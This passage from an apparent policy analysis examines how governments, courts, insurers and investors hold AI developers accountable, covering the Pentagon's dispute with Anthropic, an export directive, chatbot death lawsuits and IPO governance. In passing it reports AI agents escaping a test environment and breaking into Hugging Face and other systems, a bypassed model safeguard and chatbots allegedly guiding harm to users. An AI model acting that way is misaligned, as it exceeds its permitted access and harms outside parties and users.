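The majority in Washington thought motive mattered much less. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Under this reading, Anthropic's training methods could create the risk even if the company meant no harm and had no access to the model afterwards. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also held that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that this was harmless.

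The statutes' different wording explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Lin decided that officials were retaliating against speech, while the majority decided, on the same underlying facts, that they were responding to a refused contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems more natural for a statute about sabotage, because a supplier that announces its limits before signing has given the buyer a chance to go elsewhere.

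Both main rulings remain in effect. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work, but it can't stop them dealing with Anthropic in the rest of their business, and other federal agencies may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive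 in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### The June export directive

Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 in the second week of June. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company offered to only a few customers because of that model's cybersecurity abilities. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. An Associated Press report, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

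Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, although the directive was about foreigners. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement in Ranasinghe (2026), *Anthropic Halts Foreign Access To Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to establish each user's nationality, which an online service that does not normally ask for passports could hardly do in an evening.

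The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent these letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but they usually concern particular buyers. An order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

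According to Anthropic, the government cited national security and was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. That is a serious reason to act quickly. If a model can help people break into computers and its safeguards have failed, each day of access could do damage, and a public explanation could help attackers find the weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that less capable models from its rivals had them too.

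If Anthropic was right about its rivals, the government had singled it out. Just Security found no public explanation for this, and reported speculation that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was the reason. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that officials could now use export orders "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". Officials may have known something about Fable 5 that they could not disclose, so selective enforcement would not prove bad faith. But while the order and the evidence stay secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether it had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently or was acting on a grudge.

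The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Anthropic had negotiated with officials in the intervening weeks, and said the talks had no rules, protocol or playbook. It got its models back by bargaining rather than by passing a published test that another developer could prepare for.

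### Known standards, reasons and appeals

A government order is more likely to count as accountability rather than coercion, in Grant and Keohane's sense, if the company could have known the standard, received reasons and could appeal.

Anthropic knew which contract term the Pentagon wanted, and from 24 February it knew the deadline and the threatened penalty. It had much less reason to think that refusing the term could legally make it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described that risk as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements, and officials had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without recording any such concern. The Pentagon gave its reasons after it had imposed the penalty. According to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic received the formal determination under Section 4713 on 19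 March, ten days after it sued.

Anthropic was able to challenge the measures in court, and Lin suspended them in San Francisco 17 days after it sued. The appeals court was more cautious. In April it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials therefore face the least scrutiny when they can point to an urgent military need, which gives them the most freedom to punish a company for other reasons.

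The export directive does worse on all three counts. Neither model had been subject to export controls before, and the government had not published what level of capability or quality of safeguards would trigger an order. Anthropic was given the reasons only in outline, and the public learned of them only through Anthropic. Negotiating with the department that issued an order is a poor substitute for an appeal, because no independent body decides who was right.

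The scale of the measures also matters. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues that penalties on technology companies should be legal, proportionate and necessary, a test from human rights law on free expression. Removing Claude from weapons systems could pass that test if the Pentagon could not rely on it. Barring a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts would be very hard to defend, and the government offered Lin no evidence that so broad a ban was necessary.

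### When a buyer punishes caution

A government that refuses to buy a model exerts fiscal pressure by withholding money from a company that will not meet its terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin treated Trump's and Hegseth's measures differently because they reached far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, and so used the government's sovereign power as well as its power as a customer.

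Even an ordinary refusal to buy can encourage a developer to be less careful about safety. Fiscal accountability makes a company safer only if the buyer wants safety, and the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits. If Amodei was right about Claude's reliability, the Pentagon was penalising a supplier for accurately warning about the supplier's own product. Hegseth told him in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A developer that wanted military contracts could easily have concluded that it was better not to.

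In July, however, OpenAI stated that its contracts with the Pentagon exclude mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look very similar to those Anthropic refused to drop. The two companies' terms may differ in wording or in who decides whether a use is allowed. If they don't, the Pentagon punished one company for terms it accepted from another, and Lin's explanation that Anthropic's real offence was arguing in public becomes more convincing.

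Government orders can constrain a developer, and in an emergency they may be the only measure that is fast enough. Neither of these cases is a good example of accountability, although the courts made the Pentagon's actions more accountable. Anthropic does not object to the underlying power, which Amodei's plan would also give the government. However, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could take a smaller step without legislation by publishing the kind of threat it is addressing, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models face the same treatment.

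In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. As TechCentral points out, the plan would leave the government's export powers untouched, so the government could still suddenly force a model off the market even if it had passed every test.

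## The case for lawsuits and insurance

People harmed by an AI developer can sue it without waiting for officials to act. Supporters of legal accountability also argue that a regulator has to foresee a danger before it can write a rule against it, whereas a court can decide after someone is hurt whether the developer should have prevented the harm. Developers who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to look for dangers themselves.

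Insurers could help police developers. A developer that fears a large court award will want to insure against part of the risk, and an insurer has good reason to charge a careless company more than a careful one. AI Central's *The coverage gap* even suggests that the insurance industry could regulate AI faster than any government.

### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence claim, the victim argues that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the victim argues, for example, that the product's design was defective or that the company failed to warn people of a danger. Successful claimants usually receive compensation for what they lost. Courts can add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the company, but they generally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct.

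American internet companies have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects them from liability for what other people post on their sites. Product liability claims can get around it, as a recent California case shows. A jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, ruling that there was enough evidence that Instagram's design, regardless of its content, had harmed the child, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230 may protect AI developers even less, because their models help write the harmful text.

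Causation is harder to prove. A victim must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the company's failure, and a chatbot does most of its harm through what people decide to do after reading its replies. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so a lawyer can't simply rerun a conversation to learn what a safer version would have said. Where a business has adapted a developer's model, each company can blame the other.

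### Deaths linked to ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT was a defective product that had given him instructions, and that OpenAI had failed to warn parents of known dangers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied ChatGPT caused the death and blamed Raine's "misuse", since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. A jury would have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed to the death of someone who was already in danger.

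Similar claims followed, and the San Francisco Superior Court now handles twelve of them together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight, five of which involve deaths. In October 2026 lawyers filed three more suits in the same court, one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that finding holds up, it will be harder for OpenAI to offer the kind of alternative explanation it gave in the Raine case.

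Another October suit tries to prove carelessness in a different way. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February after she stopped taking her medication, allegedly on a schedule that ChatGPT had drawn up. Her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less force. The lawyers conclude, in a complaint quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The argument is clever because it takes the standard of care from the company's own documents, but it may also discourage developers from publishing such documents.

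When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on 1 December, the families did not yet know whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI has nevertheless changed some of its conduct. After the Raine suit, it stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron adds that it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from its consumer app. The lawsuits may have been only part of the reason, because critics had also complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable.

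### Character.AI and the judgment-proof problem

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or historical characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had believed he was in love with one of the chatbots. Other families sued too, and in early 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued Character.AI that year, Pennsylvania because a chatbot had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

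Character.AI changed its product more than OpenAI did. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, which had been the app's main attraction. The publicity also led California politicians to pass new laws on chatbot safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so lawsuits were probably one cause among several. In early December, a new company, Smirks and Pangs, agreed to buy the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney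 agreed to pay $20 million for a technology licence. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

Economists and lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to pay what a court might order. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits, and lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first. Injured people usually share what remains with other creditors. The two sales would raise less than $45 million in cash, about 3% of what Anthropic is paying authors in its copyright settlement.

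The problem also weakens deterrence. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets can choose between two dangerous designs, one that might cause $50 million of harm and another that might cause $5 billion. If either goes wrong, the owners lose the same $50 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to prefer the safer one. Claimants can sometimes get round a company's limited assets by suing a richer partner, as Garcia did with Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money than Character.AI, but the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed their resources too.

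### Anthropic's settlement and Musk's suits

The authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 could prove causation much more easily. The company had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate libraries, and American copyright law lets courts award a set sum for each work without proof of what its author lost. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful "fair use" but that keeping the pirated copies was not. Anthropic then faced a trial over damages that could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. It settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

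Authors and publishers will share about $3,000 for each eligible book. Some 350 authors opted out in the hope of winning more in their own suits (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026), but it doesn't have to stop training on books. Judge Alsup approved its practice of buying printed copies in bulk and scanning them, so developers now know a lawful way to get the same material. The case shows that private claimants can make a developer pay a very large sum when the misconduct is easy to document. It is weak evidence of how they would fare if the harm came from a model's behaviour.

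Elon Musk's suits against OpenAI have achieved less. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, sued in 2024 over the company's move away from its non-profit origins. He sought up to $134 billion. In May 2026 a jury found after less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed those claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal but had not formally done so by October, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. His competition claims, OpenAI's countersuit and court-ordered mediation continue.

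A court dismissed another suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). xAI has appealed, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. In Texas, Musk's companies accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to dominate the chatbot market. TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* reports that Musk's companies dropped Apple from the case in September and kept their claims against OpenAI.

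None of these suits has made OpenAI change its conduct, and the attorneys general, not Musk, kept its non-profit in control. But the trial revealed information that OpenAI would not have volunteered, including the work journals of its co-founder Greg Brockman, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports. Settlements reveal much less because they avoid a trial.

### How insurers price a risk

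To set a premium, an insurer estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be, then adds something for costs, profit and uncertainty. If it thought a developer had a 2% chance each year of owing $50 million, it would expect to pay out $1 million a year and would charge more. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the insurer about $500,000 a year, and it could pass on part of the saving as a discount. The insurer could also make the developer pay the first few million dollars of any claim, or refuse to cover an AI agent that moves money unless a person approves each large payment.

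AI insurers have few past claims to study, whereas car insurers can base their estimates on decades of accidents, so AI insurers often run simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls this a de facto audit. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, likes the idea of lower premiums for developers that meet higher safety standards, but he writes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that it isn't obvious cyber insurance, the nearest precedent, has been a great success.

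Insurers can also create bad incentives. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has said that if staff report a safety problem under the White House accord, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. Sacks meant this as a way to help enforce the accord, but directors who expected to lose cover might prefer that staff not put the problem in writing.

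### What insurers have done so far

In 2025 and 2026, general insurers mostly moved away from covering AI risk. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude it from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

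Insurers are particularly worried about many claims arriving at once. They can usually cover large losses because few customers suffer them in the same year. But if thousands of businesses rely on one developer's model, a single fault could harm them all at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims.

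Many businesses are covered for now. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, and the law firm Jones Day argued in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would be a backward step and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors.

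Specialist cover exists on a small scale. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Start-ups with links to the Lloyd's of London market, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo, also sell policies. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but he told the *Wall Street Journal* that cover on that scale does not exist (Hindustan Times).

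The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. These businesses might demand that the developer promise to cover any losses, which would put some of the pressure back on the developer, or they might carry the risk themselves. So far, insurers seem to be waiting to see how the lawsuits turn out rather than acting as private regulators.

### Trading audits for protection

Some reformers want governments to give developers legal protection in return for outside inspection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

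The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, make a milder proposal in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Government would choose the outcomes it wanted, on child safety or biological weapons for example, and license competing organisations to verify that developers achieve them. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care, but a victim could still produce evidence that it did not. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until governments settle who is liable for what, but could then charge verified developers less.

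The Ohio approach is safer for victims. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, so a law that protected developers from misuse claims could end such cases before a jury heard them. In exchange for that protection, the public would get inspections before anyone was hurt, which lawsuits alone can't provide. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how strict the inspectors are. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, although Ball includes safeguards against this, and Hadfield and Freedman would let the government revoke an inspector's licence.

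### When the harm is too large to compensate

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that the prospect of paying compensation cannot deter a catastrophe. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic, even the richest developer might be unable to pay the damages, and many of the victims would be dead.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the danger as well as the damage. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might qualify, because they had escaped their test environment and could have done much more harm. The developer would pay while it still had money, and other developers would have a reason to investigate near misses.

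Judges would find this hard to apply because they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and change the usual rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so they would be small whenever the actual harm was small. The plan would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

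Compulsory insurance would work earlier than lawsuits. If a developer needed a policy before it could train or release a powerful model, an insurer would have to examine the risk, and victims could collect even if the developer went bankrupt. But a $50 million policy would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe, while requiring $50 billion would amount to a ban, because nobody sells that much cover. Some industry officials want the federal government to cover the largest losses. That would make high limits possible, but unless the government charged riskier developers more, taxpayers would bear those losses and developers would have less reason to prevent them.

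## The case for investors, lenders and customers

Investors and customers can penalise a developer without first proving in court that it caused harm. A customer can quickly switch to a rival, and a lender can refuse the next loan. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Rinehart told the US government in 2023 that markets are the main source of accountability for software. They argued that companies competing for customers have to respond to complaints, protect their reputations and volunteer the information buyers want. They worry that compulsory audits could weaken this pressure by diverting staff from what customers ask for, or by costing so much that small rivals drop out.

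They concede that a customer may know far less about a product than its developer does, and that the product may harm people who never bought it. They expect new businesses to partly fix customers' lack of information, and point to companies that already sell certificates for AI systems. A certificate is less likely to protect bystanders such as Hugging Face, unless the buyer cares what happens to them.

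### Five days in November 2023

The clearest example of how quickly investors can put pressure on a developer comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft held 49% of the equity in OpenAI's business arm but learned of the decision only moments beforehand, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Other investors campaigned for his return, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that many of them also had a financial reason, since staff held valuable equity. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate him, and all but one of its remaining members agreed to leave.

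The investors had no vote on Altman's job, but they got their way because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff and the investors' money. Most of the board was replaced in five days, which few regulators could have achieved.

It is much less clear that the investors made OpenAI safer. The directors apparently acted partly because they thought Altman was rushing products to market, although Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. If safety was the reason, the investors used their power against it. Several of the company's more safety-minded researchers later left to start competing businesses.

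### Who has the votes

Shareholders normally discipline a company by voting out its directors, but investors who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO cannot. The company listed on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Under the prospectus it filed in October, its seven founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Each founder also owns ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the total vote, by Financial Express' figures, so the seven together have about 61%. If they agree, they can outvote all other shareholders on general matters.

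The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and would have to act through the directors it elects.

Before Anthropic's listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably remove the trustees. The trust's designers called this a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and planned to raise the required majority as the technology grew more powerful. According to the AI commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the new structure. Employees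 receive special votes for this purpose, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which gives most weight to those with less to gain from a high share price.

Anthropic warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or take over the company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry, but also from those who think it is being reckless.

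| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, chooses all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority |
| That body's financial interest | About 26% of the company, and a right to more shares | None |
| What other shareholders can do | Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove a third of the directors in 12 months | Holders of ordinary shares have 49.9% of the general vote |
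| What directors must consider on safety | Only the company's mission | The mission, profit and the people the company affects |

OpenAI's other shareholders have a little more power, as the table shows, and Microsoft alone owns about 27% of the company. But the Foundation could replace any directors they removed. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI's growth. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), and it will receive significantly more equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years (OpenAI, *Our structure*). Fried and Reiter think this could make directors less willing to sacrifice profit, because most of them also sit on the Foundation's board and can direct its money to causes they favour.

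Fried and Reiter nevertheless worry more than most critics about directors who are too independent of investors. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 it gave the partner the permanent right to keep selling the ice cream. The directors had harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their aim. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal and return.

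Two cases are not many, and in both the directors failed because other people had the power to undo their decision. That could equally be a reason to give such directors more power. The comparison is more persuasive as a warning about competition. If a cautious board abandons a profitable project, its engineers can take the idea elsewhere, and a rival without such a board can build it.

Ordinary shareholders in large technology companies can put proposals to a vote, but in the United States these are usually only advisory. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controls most of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reports. The activists had identified an expensive risk early but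 couldn't make the company deal with it.

### What a listing reveals

Shareholders with little voting power can still read a company's accounts and sell their shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed how much cash it had, what it owed for computing and how far it relied on its biggest customers. It also listed risks, including doubts about how to stop its models causing harm and the possibility of blackmail by uncontrolled models. American law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, so these statements carry more legal risk than a blog post about safety.

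Still, a prospectus is written to sell shares. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly, plays down its willingness to pay for safety and tries to sound like a normal company. If that is right, Anthropic's managers did not expect investors to reward them for dwelling on safety.

OpenAI has disclosed much less. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, so investors could not read the details. The company said it might wait to list because some things it wants to do are "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A developer that can raise money privately, as OpenAI did with $122 billion in March, can delay public scrutiny for a long time.

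### How risk affects the cost of money

Investors can demand a higher return if they think a developer has become riskier to own. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt, which it would repay after its other debts if it failed, yields about 8.5%. If an accident added one percentage point to the interest on $10 billion of new debt, Anthropic would pay an extra $100 million a year. That is a hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, but small for a company that took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

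Lenders should in theory be more cautious than shareholders. Bondholders get at most repayment with interest, so they gain little from a spectacular new model and could lose the whole loan in a ruinous accident. But Anthropic has also borrowed through convertible notes, which turn into shares. The rising value of these notes and similar instruments accounts for about $72 billion of the $80 billion loss it reported for the first half of 2026. Anyone holding them had as much reason as a shareholder to want fast growth. Neither lenders nor shareholders can price in the worst case, since, as thezvi points out, the stock and the bond would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

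Lenders would also have less reason to watch a developer closely if they expected the government to rescue it. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, but later retracted this. By June 2026 OpenAI was talking to the Trump administration about the government taking a stake in the company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from the company's growth while deciding whether to restrain it.

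The cost of an AI accident to a developer's owners is hard to measure. Economists usually estimate it with an event study. They use the movement of an industry index to estimate how the developer's shares would have moved without the news, and attribute any difference to the news. Suppose the shares normally move in line with the index, and after an accident they fall 5% while the index falls 1%. The accident seems to have cost the owners 4%. But if the index fell because investors expected the accident to bring new rules for the whole industry, the true cost was nearer 5%. If investors instead expected customers to switch to rivals, the rivals' shares would rise and lift the index, and the accident would look more expensive than it was. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that AI news often moves the shares of other companies, including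 some in different industries.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Google and Microsoft did, but they earn so much from other products that an AI accident might barely affect their share prices.

Investors do react to bad news about Anthropic, but rough evidence suggests they worry more about slower growth than about escaped agents. When the company listed, buyers knew about the hacking incidents and the European Commission's questions, yet they paid $83 a share, above the expected range. The price rose 17% on the first day, although the wider market fell by more than 2%. By contrast, prediction markets had marked Anthropic down by about 4% after it reported that third-quarter revenue had grown by only 45% in three months.

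Investors give some weight to governance. PitchBook's *Anthropic, the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research report for investors, gave Anthropic a provisional governance score of 8.0. PitchBook expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on the founders' control and the trust's status. The report also treated Anthropic's reliance on a few computing suppliers as a risk that would lower the share price. A good governance score may attract investors, but PitchBook was assessing who would control Anthropic, not whether its models were safe.

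### Conditions attached to funding

Investors have the most influence before they hand over the money. In October 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that OpenAI completed its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank wanted OpenAI to remove a cap on investors' profits. OpenAI removed it. The company had also planned to end the non-profit's control, but the attorneys general, not SoftBank, prevented that.

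Microsoft had leverage over the same restructuring because it had a claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Besides its stake, Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032, as *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports. OpenAI had to renegotiate its terms with Microsoft before it could form alliances with Amazon and Google, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*.

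Cloud and chip companies can also demand that a developer spend money with them. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion, some of it only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Such payments could in principle depend on passing an independent safety audit. Microsoft and SoftBank, however, used their leverage to secure returns, sales and access to models.

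Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares without general voting rights, so their influence comes mainly from supplying its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses what it pays for.

### Do investors reward speed?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors could put a price on risk but more often reward speed. They write that the money already spent on data centres can't be recovered and that valuations assume continued progress, so investors won't let developers slow down.

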